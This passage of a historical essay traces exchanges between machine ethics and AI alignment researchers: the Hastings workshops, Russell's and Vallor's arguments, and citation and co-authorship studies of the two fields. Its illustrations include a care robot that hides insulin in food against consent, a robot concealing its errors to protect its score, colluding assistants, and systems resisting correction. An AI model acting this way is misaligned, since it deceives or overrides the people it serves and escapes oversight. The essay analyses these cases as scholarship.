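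At the first workshop, participants explained their fields to one another. The second covered value alignment and machine ethics in more depth. For the third, in spring 2018, the group chose a case both sides could work on, a digital assistant that learns its owner's preferences and acts on them. Such assistants might start by arranging meetings with one another and go on to coordinate share purchases in ways that border on illegal collusion. An assistant could do this while serving its owner's preferences perfectly, so the machine ethicists had something to add. Russell wanted to know when an assistant should ask its owner instead of risking a mistake, and how to stop it from constantly pestering other people for its owner's benefit.

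At first, AI researchers tended to feel that ethicists made the issues too complicated, while ethicists found the AI researchers' proposals too simple. David Roscoe, a Hastings adviser who described himself as the only layperson in the room, noticed tension between the people building AI and those worried about its effects. He thought they challenged each other respectfully, but he also recorded a fear that outsiders might have little choice but to trust the insiders.

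### Preferences, justice and rights

Shannon Vallor sorted the disagreement into concepts, methods and practical priorities in her essay for the Hastings report.

Alignment researchers describe what people want in terms of preferences and utility functions, which can represent immoral aims as well as moral ones. Many ethicists doubted that such terms could express justice, dignity or autonomy, because these values conflict with one another and the right balance depends on the circumstances. For example, people generally let adults take risks, even though confining everyone would be safer, yet they also accept laws that require seat belts. No fixed rule determines when safety should come before freedom, but people can give reasons for their judgments. Vallor thought these reasons were more than statements of preference, because neither what people want now nor what they chose in the past reliably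 shows what they ought to do.

Alignment researchers replied that a robot that locks people up to keep them safe has misread their preferences, and that the purpose of their work was to prevent such misreadings. This is a good answer when the robot has misunderstood people, but it is less convincing when the robot understands them perfectly and they want something unjust. Suppose most patients on a ward want the robot to serve a foreign patient last. The robot can count the foreign patient's wishes too, and they may be stronger than anyone else's, but if it simply adds up preferences, those of enough other patients will outweigh them. To treat the foreign patient fairly however many others object, the robot needs a principle that does not come from adding up preferences.

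Some alignment researchers later made similar objections. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) called the dominant approach "preferentist" because it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying preferences. They rejected this approach and described alternatives. Carroll worked at Berkeley, Russell's university. The debate continued in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, where Li (2026) examined where it is wrong to assume that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values.

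### Learning from behaviour

Vallor's second topic was method, for which she drew on a paper from AAAI's workshop on AI, ethics and society. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued that inverse reinforcement learning cannot produce ethical machines by itself.

One difficulty is choosing whom the machine should watch. Arnold and his co-authors imagine a program in a simulated shop. It has $50, and a trinket worth $60 to it costs $30. Buying the trinket leaves the program $30 better off. Stealing it brings $60, minus a $100 penalty if the program is caught. Stealing therefore leaves it better off on average than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent, so a program that learns by trial and error will steal. A second program that learns its goals by watching the first will also steal.

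Russell's version of the method avoids part of this problem, because his robot tries to serve the person it observes instead of copying that person's goals. But a robot that serves a thief will help with the theft unless it also weighs the shopkeeper's interests. Designers could show the robot only good conduct, but they would first have to decide what good conduct is.

Arnold and his colleagues also pointed out that people judge not only behaviour but also what someone intended, what reasons they had, which norms applied, and what they would have done if things had been different. Two robots might follow the same norm of attending to someone in pain through very different actions, one by calling a nurse and the other by holding the patient's hand. A machine that has learned only what to do may lack the reasons for its actions, so it cannot explain them, and people cannot easily correct it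 by talking to it. Vallor added that moral reasons allow people to take responsibility for outcomes, negotiate when their values conflict, and learn from their mistakes.

The most technical objection concerns time. The paper makes it with abstract symbols, but a care robot can illustrate it. Suppose the robot has to go from its charger to a patient's bedside, report to the nurses' station, return to the bedside with the nurses' instructions, and then go back to the charger. At the bedside, the right next move depends on where the robot has just been.

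Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. A robot can maximize any such reward by always taking the same action in the same situation. But if it always goes from the bedside to the nurses, it never gets back to its charger, and if it always goes from the bedside to the charger, it never reports, so no reward of this kind can produce the right route.

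Designers can solve this by including the robot's history in the description of its situation. If they include all of it, no situation ever occurs twice, which Arnold and his co-authors thought would make generalising impractical. If they include only the morally relevant parts, something other than the learning method has to determine which parts those are. Large neural networks now learn from long histories that never repeat exactly, so the objection about generalising is weaker than it was in 2017. This does not affect the objection about reasons. Nate Soares, a safety researcher, had already given a related warning in 2015 that observation alone might not capture what makes an action ethical.

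### Rules and their spirit

Explicit rules also have familiar problems. Vallor's example is Kant's ban on lying, which seems to forbid lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. If programmers treat the ban as one duty among several, they need another rule to rank them, and nobody has found one that works in every case. A robot built this way might make grave mistakes, freeze when rules conflict, or resolve the conflict arbitrarily.

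Vallor and Arnold and colleagues at Tufts University both saw promise in a hybrid of explicit norms and learning. In the Tufts version, people state norms in a logical language, and the machine pursues rewards only through actions that satisfy those norms as fully as possible. In one example, a program on a nine-square grid can reach either of two goals, but the easier one is forbidden. An ordinary learning program would go to the forbidden goal, while one given the explicit norm learns the longer route to the other. The machine could also learn norms from instructions in ordinary language or infer them from examples.

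Other researchers continued this work. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz tested inverse reinforcement learning against a system that infers norms, and explained how a machine could infer norms even from an agent that acts only on rewards. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson cited the 2017 criticisms when they argued for value alignment based on logic.

Researchers were still developing new methods with this approach in 2025. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a system that treats each norm as a separate objective for a learning agent. The system is meant to overcome the limits of an earlier version, in which designers had to set penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever the norms changed.

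In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, the Tufts researchers Arnold and Scheutz also wrote that no proposal in their own field, machine ethics, had dealt with the spirit of a norm, whether it used logic or data. A robot ordered never to enter a bedroom without permission should still go in when it hears the patient fall. The hybrid machine would need information about the rule's purpose, which Vallor found missing from a machine that learns only from behaviour.

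### Cases without a right answer

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, did not attend the Hastings workshops but spoke to safety researchers elsewhere. According to Future of Life Institute (2017), he gave a short talk called "Moral gray spaces" at its workshop on value alignment in Long Beach in December 2017. Two months later he gave an invited talk at the first AIES conference, which AIES lists as "AI Decisions, Risk, and Ethics: Beyond Value Alignment".

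The titles suggest a concern with choices that good values alone do not settle. For example, a care robot might hear two patients call at once, one in pain and the other frightened. Even if it had learned exactly how much people care about pain and fear, there might be no single right choice. Wallach and Marchant (2018) made a similar point in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* about a self-driving car that will kill someone whatever it does, but they thought a society could still debate such cases and tell manufacturers what it would accept. On this view, some of the answers alignment researchers hoped to learn from people do not exist until people have decided on them together.

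Francesca Rossi told the Carnegie Council audience that Lin had compared ethics to traffic laws. Without such laws, people would drive much more slowly because they would never know where other cars might come from. Rossi used the comparison to answer engineers who feared that checking for bias would delay their products. It gave them a reason to listen to ethicists, but no guidance on how to build anything.

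### Russell's reply

Russell answered the machine ethicists in his essay for the Hastings report. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two young children. Alice does it by reflex. Bob is moved by Connie's situation, considers whether the money would do more good at a shelter, then gives it to her. One could reasonably see value in Bob's thought and sympathy that Alice's reflex lacks.

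Russell thought it much harder to see any moral difference between Alice and Bob if they are machines with no experiences. He argued that people build machines to bring about consequences, so they should build machines whose consequences they prefer. A virtuous machine would be a poor achievement if its actions were terrible for humanity. In his view, if two machines have the same effects, the computations behind those effects have no moral importance.

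This is a strong argument, partly because Russell did not need to deny that a person's character may matter for its own sake. He asked only why the same should be true of a machine that feels nothing. An ethicist who wants moral reasoning in a machine then has to show that it makes the machine act better.

Russell also offered an alternative. The robot in his group's cooperative game is unsure what people want. When a patient says no, the robot learns that she does not want what it was about to do, so it stops, even though it has no concept of autonomy. It lets people switch it off for the same reason.

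Russell has the better argument about moral worth, at least for machines without experiences. But Vallor's case for moral reasoning in machines rested mainly on reliability. Russell's conclusion assumes that "the actual consequences are identical", and designers cannot check this in advance. Two care robots might behave identically in every test even though one has learned that patients have a right to refuse and the other has learned that nurses avoid arguments. They could behave differently the first time a patient refuses politely with no nurse nearby.

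In another essay in the same report, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman use chess to show why a program's past results aren't enough to judge whether it can be trusted. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, searched systematically through possible moves and replies. AlphaZero, a stronger program from 2017, relies more on a neural network's evaluation of each position. Gomes and Selman considered AlphaZero less trustworthy because its network might evaluate some unusual positions very inaccurately, whereas Deep Blue would work through them by searching.

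Russell could accept all of this. The robot's reasoning would then matter because of the behaviour it produces, and an explanation that helps a patient's family is a good consequence. Much of the dispute then becomes an engineering question about which kind of machine copes better with unfamiliar cases, and neither side had built a system capable enough to answer it.

Engineering does not settle which consequences are good. Russell judged consequences by people's preferences, but he recognized that some preferences come from sadism, envy or malice, and he asked whether machines should ignore these. Designers who build machines to ignore them are making a moral judgment that goes beyond recording what people want.

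### A machine that changes its mind

Vallor also reported that people on the alignment side worried moral reasoning could make machines more dangerous. A machine that can think about ethics can also revise its ethics, and its conclusions might drift away from human morality and interests. A care robot might decide, after careful thought, that a patient's life matters more than her consent, and start hiding insulin in her food.

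Machine ethicists can point out that people's morals have also changed, often because a few people reasoned their way to views that most others rejected. A machine that could never do this would preserve the moral mistakes of its time. But its designers may be unable to tell whether a machine that departs from common morality is right. Until they can, a machine that accepts correction is safer, even if it is sometimes wrong. This favours Russell's design over an independent moral reasoner, though a machine can have explicit moral rules and still let people make the final decision.

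In Russell's design, a machine's overconfidence about people's preferences could do as much harm as overconfidence about ethics. He told the Carnegie Council audience that the proof of the design's benefits fails once the machine is no longer uncertain about what people want. A robot that was sure it knew its patient's preferences would have no reason to take her refusal seriously.

### What Russell took from the exchange

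Russell's group had developed the basic idea of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning before the first workshop, but he said the workshops helped him refine it and relate it to older work on human welfare and right action. He said ethicists kept telling AI researchers to read various works and warning them that there was more to the question than they imagined. He thought most AI researchers would simply have added up everyone's preferences, if they had considered the matter at all.

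Russell took several problems about welfare from these conversations. One concerned the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", someone who gets so much more out of everything than other people that a machine maximising total happiness would give that person nearly all its help. Russell also saw a practical version of the problem, in which everyone has a reason to exaggerate because a robot gives more help to those who seem to care more. His essay lists his group's own theorem about people with different beliefs as another puzzle in this area.

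Other problems came from psychology. Daniel Kahneman, who took part in the project, argued that people have an "experiencing self" and a "remembering self", which can disagree about the same event. A patient may suffer through a long treatment but remember it as bearable because it ended gently. Russell asked which self a machine should serve. A machine that learns from what patients say afterwards serves the remembering self.

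Russell also worried that machines could change people's preferences. He blamed social media algorithms, which he said had pushed hundreds of millions of people towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. A machine that aims to satisfy people can likewise succeed by changing what they want. A care robot might gradually teach a lonely patient to want only its company, and then satisfy her completely. Her final preferences would not show whether this was good for her. Russell called for philosophical work on when it is rational for preferences to change, and for ways to stop machines from making people content with whatever they already have.

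In his essay, he judged machines by consequences rather than by duty or virtue. He told the Carnegie Council audience that after one of his talks a canon of Westminster Abbey had called utilitarianism "complete crap", on the grounds that people also have to think about rights and virtues. He tried to solve many of the ethicists' problems within his own theory. Machine ethicists could fairly complain that he had left out their main claim, but he had stated his reasons for rejecting it.

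Wallach designed the project to bring neglected fields into the discussion, but its workshops may also have helped to fund a major centre of safety research. Russell said that CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, came about partly because of a workshop, since some participants had connections with foundations that then supported it. Open Philanthropy made a large gift to set up the centre shortly after the first workshop, and one of its programme officers, Daniel Dewey, is on the list of participants.

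### Near-term harms and superintelligence

The third part of Vallor's account concerns priorities. Many machine ethicists feared that talk of superintelligence would draw money and attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Many alignment researchers replied that even a small chance of catastrophe justified urgent work. They compared the risk to a 1 per cent chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth this century.

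At one workshop Russell asked whether the others would want to start work on safety now if there were even a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within 50 years. Everyone, including the firm sceptics, agreed that they should take the possibility seriously. This was progress, but as Wallach and colleagues point out, it did not settle how much money the work deserved. The asteroid comparison doesn't settle that either, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and what would deflect it, while nobody in 2018 could say which research would make a superintelligent machine safe.

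The participants also disagreed about whether work on current systems would help with later ones. Some safety researchers thought that a superintelligent system would get around any safeguard designed for a weaker one. Others replied that advanced AI would probably develop from the systems that solved earlier problems, so methods for explaining a neural network's decisions would be useful for both. Later developments favour the second view. People now get medical advice from the same general-purpose models that researchers study for loss of control, so it is hard to classify a project as being about only current or only future systems.

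### Two attempts at institutions

Huw Price, a philosopher known for his work on time and physics, did more to build institutions than to develop either side's arguments. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He then became the first academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge in 2016 and studied both the immediate and long-term effects of AI. Like Lin, he is not on the Hastings list of participants. He met machine ethicists and safety researchers through his centres and AIES, where he chaired Lin's talk.

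Wallach's plan was more ambitious. In 2015 he and Marchant had proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for new technologies, which they compared to the conductor of an orchestra. The committee would track what governments, companies and professional bodies were doing about AI, point out gaps and bring people together to fill them. It would rely mainly on standards and codes of conduct, which are quicker to change than laws but harder to enforce. Wallach and Marchant suggested enforcing them indirectly. For example, American regulators could treat breaking a publicly adopted code as deceiving customers, and insurers could refuse to cover companies that ignored accepted standards.

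At the third Hastings workshop, Wallach proposed holding an International Congress for the Governance of AI in 2020 or 2021. The participants all thought this was too slow and asked for a congress within a year if possible. In September 2018, 70 representatives of companies, UN bodies and other organisations met in New York and endorsed a date in November 2019.

The congress missed that date too. City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* announced a meeting of up to 450 people at the National Museum on 16–18 April 2020. The pandemic forced the organisers to call it off six weeks beforehand, according to the congress's website, ICGAI. They hoped to meet in Prague in May 2021 instead, but World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)* records that they settled for two online events that spring. The congress was therefore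 much smaller than planned and took place in 2021, one of the years the workshop had considered too late.

By then it aimed to help existing initiatives cooperate, which had not been its original purpose. In his opening speech, which appears in Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), Wallach said that there had been very little international activity on AI when planning began, but that by some counts there were now more than 150 lists of principles. The organisers' main proposal was a Global Governance Network for AI, and they expected that any such body would at first have no power to enforce decisions. The initiative ended in 2021.

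Wallach's speech dealt with inequality, declining trust in international institutions, and companies that use talk of ethics as a cover. He did not mention machines that reason morally or the control of superintelligence. In their 2018 paper, he and Marchant had already treated machine ethics and value alignment as different names for one engineering challenge. Someone planning how to govern AI could see the dispute that had dominated the Hastings workshops as a detail for engineers to sort out.

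Wallach has continued to work on governance. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, lists him as founder and co-director of the Carnegie Council's AI and Equality Initiative, which he runs with Anja Kaspersen, who took part in all three workshops. His book *A Dangerous Master*, on how to keep technology under human control, came out again in 2024.

Vallor published *The AI Mirror* the same year. She worried more about people losing confidence in their own judgment and deferring to systems that reflect the past than about machines escaping human control. Russell had ended his Hastings essay with a similar fear, that people might stop passing on their knowledge once machines could run civilisation for them. He compared them to passengers on a cruise ship who no longer understand how it works. He wrote that well-designed machines might insist that people stay in charge, but that lazy and short-sighted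 people might not listen.

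## What citations and co-authorship show about the link

Many researchers never attended the meetings in Puerto Rico, at AAAI or at Hastings, and knew the other field only from print. If safety researchers ignored the go-betweens and the machine ethics work they represented, the main safety agendas should cite little of that work. Citations in three agendas from 2015 and 2016 can be used to check this, and citations in a 2020 survey of machine ethics can be used to check whether that field ignored safety research.

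### Three safety agendas

The oldest agenda discussed machine ethics at the greatest length. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* to accompany FLI's open letter, and listed machine ethics as one of five topics for research in law and ethics. They asked how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage, how experts should involve the public, and whether national standards should settle such trade-offs. They gave no references for this discussion.

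They turned to the machine ethics literature later, when discussing how designers decide what good behaviour is. They cited Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* for the point that some ethical theories need too much computation to guide a machine in an emergency, so designers may need approximations that take less. They also cited articles by Peter Asaro and John Sullins on computer models of ethical reasoning, which might help with this. The fourth machine ethics work they cited was Alan Winfield's paper on the robot that stops people falling into a hole, which they used as an example of work on verifying robots. *Moral Machines* is missing from the 85 references in the version they posted online in 2016, probably by mistake, since Russell's own textbook is missing too.

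In the long-term half of the agenda, Russell and his two co-authors wrote that spelling out human preferences for powerful machines "in the style of near-future machine ethics may not be practical". They compared it to turning a body of law into a machine's goals. Nobody could do this in 2015, and the result would be poor anyway, because lawmakers assume that people with ordinary human values will interpret the text case by case. The three therefore preferred machines that learn values, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning.

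This rejects, with reasons, only the part of machine ethics that relies on explicit rules. Wallach and Allen had themselves suggested a machine that acquires good character roughly as a child does. The agenda mentions methods inspired by how people acquire ethical values but doesn't connect them to Wallach and Allen's book.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for machine learning researchers. They concentrated on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. For example, a cleaning robot might use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well on factory floors. None of their 170 references is by a machine ethicist. The closest are these:

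- a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people
- a 2015 article by Ernest Davis on ethical guidelines for a superintelligence
- a paper by Stuart Armstrong, a safety researcher at Oxford, from AAAI's 2015 workshop on AI and ethics.

Amodei and colleagues looked beyond their own field. They described engineers who had verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, institutes that study superintelligence, and six related problems that included privacy, security and fairness, with six references for fairness alone. The researchers they noticed in neighbouring fields would soon dominate AI ethics. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had money from the same FLI programme that funded Conitzer, Rossi and Wallach, but having the same funder did not lead them to read the same work.

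*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from MIRI, describes eight problems, such as how to build a system that stops once it has done well enough. It cites about 110 works, none by machine ethicists. Five of the works came from workshops on AI and ethics at AAAI and IJCAI, where both machine ethicists and safety researchers presented, but safety researchers wrote all five.

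One warning from Taylor and colleagues touches on an old question in ethics, whether pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake. If a machine became certain that people ultimately value the sensation of pleasure, it might gather vast resources and put as many people as possible on opiates. Taylor and colleagues treated the question as one about what people in fact value, which a machine might get wrong.

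The two agendas from 2016 are better evidence about machine ethics in general than about the researchers who worked in both fields. Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong did not publish their proposals for moral decision-making until 2017, and Rossi's paper with Greene had only just come out. *Moral Machines* was already eight years old, so its absence from the agendas' citations is more significant.

Reference lists also omit advice that people gave in person. Russell and his co-authors thanked Rossi, Selman and Horvitz for feedback on the 2015 agenda. Mallah (2017) thanked Conitzer and Selman for comments on an FLI survey of safety research that borrowed heavily from all three agendas. Safety researchers consulted people who linked the two fields, though they cited hardly any machine ethics.

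### A survey of ethical machines

Researchers in each field neglected the other's work. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 49 papers on 48 machines whose software includes some ethical theory. They searched eight databases for "implementation" with terms such as "machine ethics" or "robot ethics", then looked through related work and other papers by the same first authors.

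Their 155 references include none of the three safety agendas and nothing on inverse reinforcement learning. Four of the references come from AI safety or the philosophy of alignment. They cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the danger of giving machines values directly, and a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel as an example of a theoretical essay. They mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" only to explain that they had left it out of their search because it describes theoretical work. They credited the term to another safety researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, although the work they cited for it is by Yudkowsky.

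The fourth is Armstrong's workshop paper about a machine that can adopt new values without interference from its old ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues counted it among their 48 ethical machines. The two safety agendas from 2016 also cite it, so one of the few works that both fields used came from a shared venue.

| Document | References | Works from the other field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | 85 | 4, one of them missing from the list | Cost of moral reasoning; verifying robots |
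| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 0 | – |
| Taylor and colleagues | about 110 | 0 | – |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 155 | 4 | Danger of built-in values; theoretical background; a term left out of the search; one ethical machine |

These counts depend on who is considered a machine ethicist. For example, Amodei and colleagues cite one machine ethics paper if Weld and Etzioni's is included in that field.

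The machine ethics survey also cites little work by researchers who were active in both fields. Wallach co-wrote five of its references, but Russell is cited only for a textbook, and Conitzer, Rossi and Sinnott-Armstrong are not cited at all, although their main papers were two to four years old by then. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded general proposals that lacked technical detail, which explains some of these gaps. The Duke team's kidney exchange software seems to meet the criteria, but its designers wrote about aligning an algorithm with "human values", and that phrase was not among the search terms. Researchers who worked in both fields could therefore be hard to find in one because they used the vocabulary of the other.

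### What the operator wants

Safety researchers also had a principled reason for leaving ethics aside. Taylor and colleagues asked how to align a system with "the interests of the operators" rather than with morality. According to MIRI, their first three topics concerned systems that act on their users' short-term preferences. Researchers can state that aim without a moral theory.

Christiano, who had suggested many of the ideas in MIRI's agenda, made the aim explicit in a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He called an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns motives and leaves out competence and moral quality. A care robot is still aligned with the hospital if it brings the wrong tablets because it misread a label, but not if it hides the mistake to protect its score. The definition does not address what the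 hospital ought to want when a patient refuses her medicine.

The definition came too late to guide the 2016 agendas, but they already divided the work in a similar way. There is a good case for this division, because a machine that is not trying to do what anyone asks will not follow an ethicist's advice either, and engineers can work on that problem without waiting for philosophers to agree.

The definition is harder to apply when a machine has several operators, as when the hospital, the nurse and the patient all give the care robot instructions. Critch and Krueger discussed such cases in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They noted that MIRI's first agenda, from 2014, did not directly address systems with several stakeholders. They suggested that the law and ethics section of the 2015 agenda, a section that included machine ethics, could be read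 as a discussion of that problem.

Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind, made a broader objection in his 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He argued that the technical and moral parts of alignment affect each other because the way engineers build a system limits the values they can give it. A system that learns by maximising reward fits theories that judge actions by their results more easily than it fits theories about rights and duties. Engineers who pick the method first have therefore already made part of the moral choice.

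Gabriel also distinguished between aligning a machine with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A care robot that follows a patient's instructions may act against her interests. He wanted fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, and did not expect anyone to find the one true morality for machines. He thought social choice might be one way to find such principles.

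The history of chatbots supports him, because engineers training reward models adopted the Borda count without deciding to. But some problems depend little on which moral theory is right. Almost any theory would condemn a care robot that hides its errors from the nurses. Christiano's division works well for such problems, but much less well when the operators disagree or the training method favours one sort of value.

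### A map of 4,564 researchers

Co-authorship shows who worked with whom, which citations do not. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics research at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They began with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then discarded papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

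A paper counted as safety if it matched only safety terms, as ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and as mixed if it matched both. About 10 per cent were mixed. Each author's label came from the labels of their papers. The network contains the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and a tie joins any two people who wrote a paper together.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of ties join people from the same group, a measure called homophily. The rate is 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall rate is higher than both because a tie between the groups lowers both groups' rates but counts only once in the total. If there were 100 ties within safety, the published rates would imply about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, so about 177 of the 213 ties would be within a group.

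| Rate | Ties within the group | All ties counted | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 136 | 73.5% |
| Ethics | 77 | 113 | 68% |
| Overall | 177 | 213 | 83% |

The calculation requires every author to be labelled either safety or ethics, yet 51 per cent of authors in the network count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller may have left these people out, but then there would be no ties between the groups and homophily would be 100 per cent, because someone who has written only safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. More probably, they assigned each mixed author to the side that person leaned towards. In that case, many of the ties counted as within one group involve people who have worked on both subjects.

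The 51 per cent also can't be read as a count of people who linked the two fields, because one word from each list is enough to make a paper mixed. "Interpretability" is a safety term and "facial recognition" an ethics term, so a paper on interpreting facial recognition systems would qualify even if its authors had never met anyone from the other field. People with more papers also have more chances to use words from both lists, and among all 20,690 authors only 18 per cent are mixed.

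Still, the two groups are divided. Far more than half of co-authorship ties stay within a group, whereas only about half would if the groups were about the same size and people ignored the labels when choosing co-authors.

### Paths through a few people

If Alice and Carol have each written with Bob, a path of two steps connects them. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest path between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, where one existed. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of these paths.

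Most large networks have hubs, so Roytburg and Miller made two comparisons to test whether this apparent heavy dependence on a few go-betweens was unusual. In one, they kept all the ties and randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics". In the other, they kept each person's number of co-authors but chose the co-authors at random.

| Share of paths between the groups | Actual network | Random labels | Random co-authors |
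|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 50 authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

Assigning the safety and ethics labels at random removes the divide between the two fields, but the top 1 per cent of researchers still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths, compared with 58 per cent under the real labels. The divide therefore accounts for about five percentage points. The rest comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people with many co-authors connect everyone else.

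Roytburg and Miller interpreted the fall to zero after removing 100 authors as a sign that the link between the fields is extremely fragile. The same fall occurs in both random versions. It probably happens because the 100 people removed included the whole top 1 per cent, so no paths could run through them any more.

Removing authors had a milder effect on homophily, which rose from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent without the 100 best-connected people and to 90.7 per cent without the top 400. The 2025 abstract included the claim that removing even a few authors or papers would dramatically increase segregation. Roytburg and Miller's July 2026 abstract does not include it.

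An informal map of co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 also shows a network held together by a small group of people who have worked at several institutions, often moving between universities and companies. The map covers only safety research, so a network can depend on a few people even within a single field, which is another reason for caution.

The distances between researchers are more informative. The next table gives the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

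| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs from different groups are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random, so the groups are further apart than chance would make them. But within that distance, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers are. Ethics researchers are loosely connected to one another, perhaps because they work in smaller teams. The shortfall in connections between the groups is greatest at three steps, which suggests that the divide matters most for close collaboration. By seven steps, the difference between these pairs and the average for pairs within a group is small enough to be due to chance.

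### A different kind of ethics

The study's largest limitation here is that most of its 102 ethics terms concern bias, discrimination, privacy, governance and similar subjects rather than machine ethics, though "machine ethics" is one of the terms. Roytburg and Miller told the language model to count value alignment as safety. They also told it to reject papers that apply AI to an ethical problem in another field, which could rule out work on kidney exchange. The model could classify a paper on a care robot that respects refusals as ethics or safety, or reject it. The study also leaves out journals, where many philosophers publish.

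Another problem is that the data begin in 2020, the last year of the period covered here. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. The number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,300, and more than half of the six years' total date from 2025. A network covering those years therefore mostly describes people who took up safety after the workshops and conferences of 2015–2020.

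Silva and Oduro focused on racism, not machine ethics, but they also measured how discussion of harm differs between the two fields. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Because Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one category, their figures cannot show how much work belongs to both.

### Papers that mention the other field

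Researchers can engage with another field without co-authoring a paper with anyone in it, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and had a language model score each one from 1 to 4 on how directly it discusses the other field, and again on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The two scores place each paper in one of four groups.

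| Group | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not discuss the other field in substance | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledges the other field but keeps to a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Looks for common ground while stating the disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

By this measure, fewer than 2 per cent of the papers bridged the fields. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were both more common in safety papers.

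The 95.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence of disengagement than it appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper can get the lowest score just by never mentioning the other field. Most papers on reward models or biased hiring software have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field's priorities. A fair test would compare the figure with that for two fields without such tensions, such as computer vision and robotics.

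Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend starting from shared problems but leave open whether the communities can or should come together. Conitzer and Rossi had already tried this approach with the problem of combining preferences, and the 2024 position paper on social choice continued it.

Even a perfect version of this count would miss much of what the go-betweens did, because it treats every paper from the AIES conference as AI ethics. Rossi and her fellow organisers put papers on AI safety and papers on moral decisions by machines on the same programme. Ryan Carey's 2018 paper on systems that resist correction, for example, is AI safety by any ordinary standard, but the count classes it as ethics.

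## Why few researchers followed them

Several people continued the work of the researchers who had been active in both fields. Most of them built their careers in AI safety rather than machine ethics, and some work inside AI companies. The evidence for this is partial and comes from the careers of the earlier researchers' students and colleagues, since counts of papers can't show whether anyone took over from them.

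### Students and colleagues

The Duke team was a likely source of successors, because Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong trained students of computer science, philosophy and statistics together. Bass Connections, a Duke programme for joint research by staff and students, lists ten Duke students on the team across *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* and *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*. At least two of the ten, Rachel Freedman and Caspar Oesterheld, later worked in AI safety.

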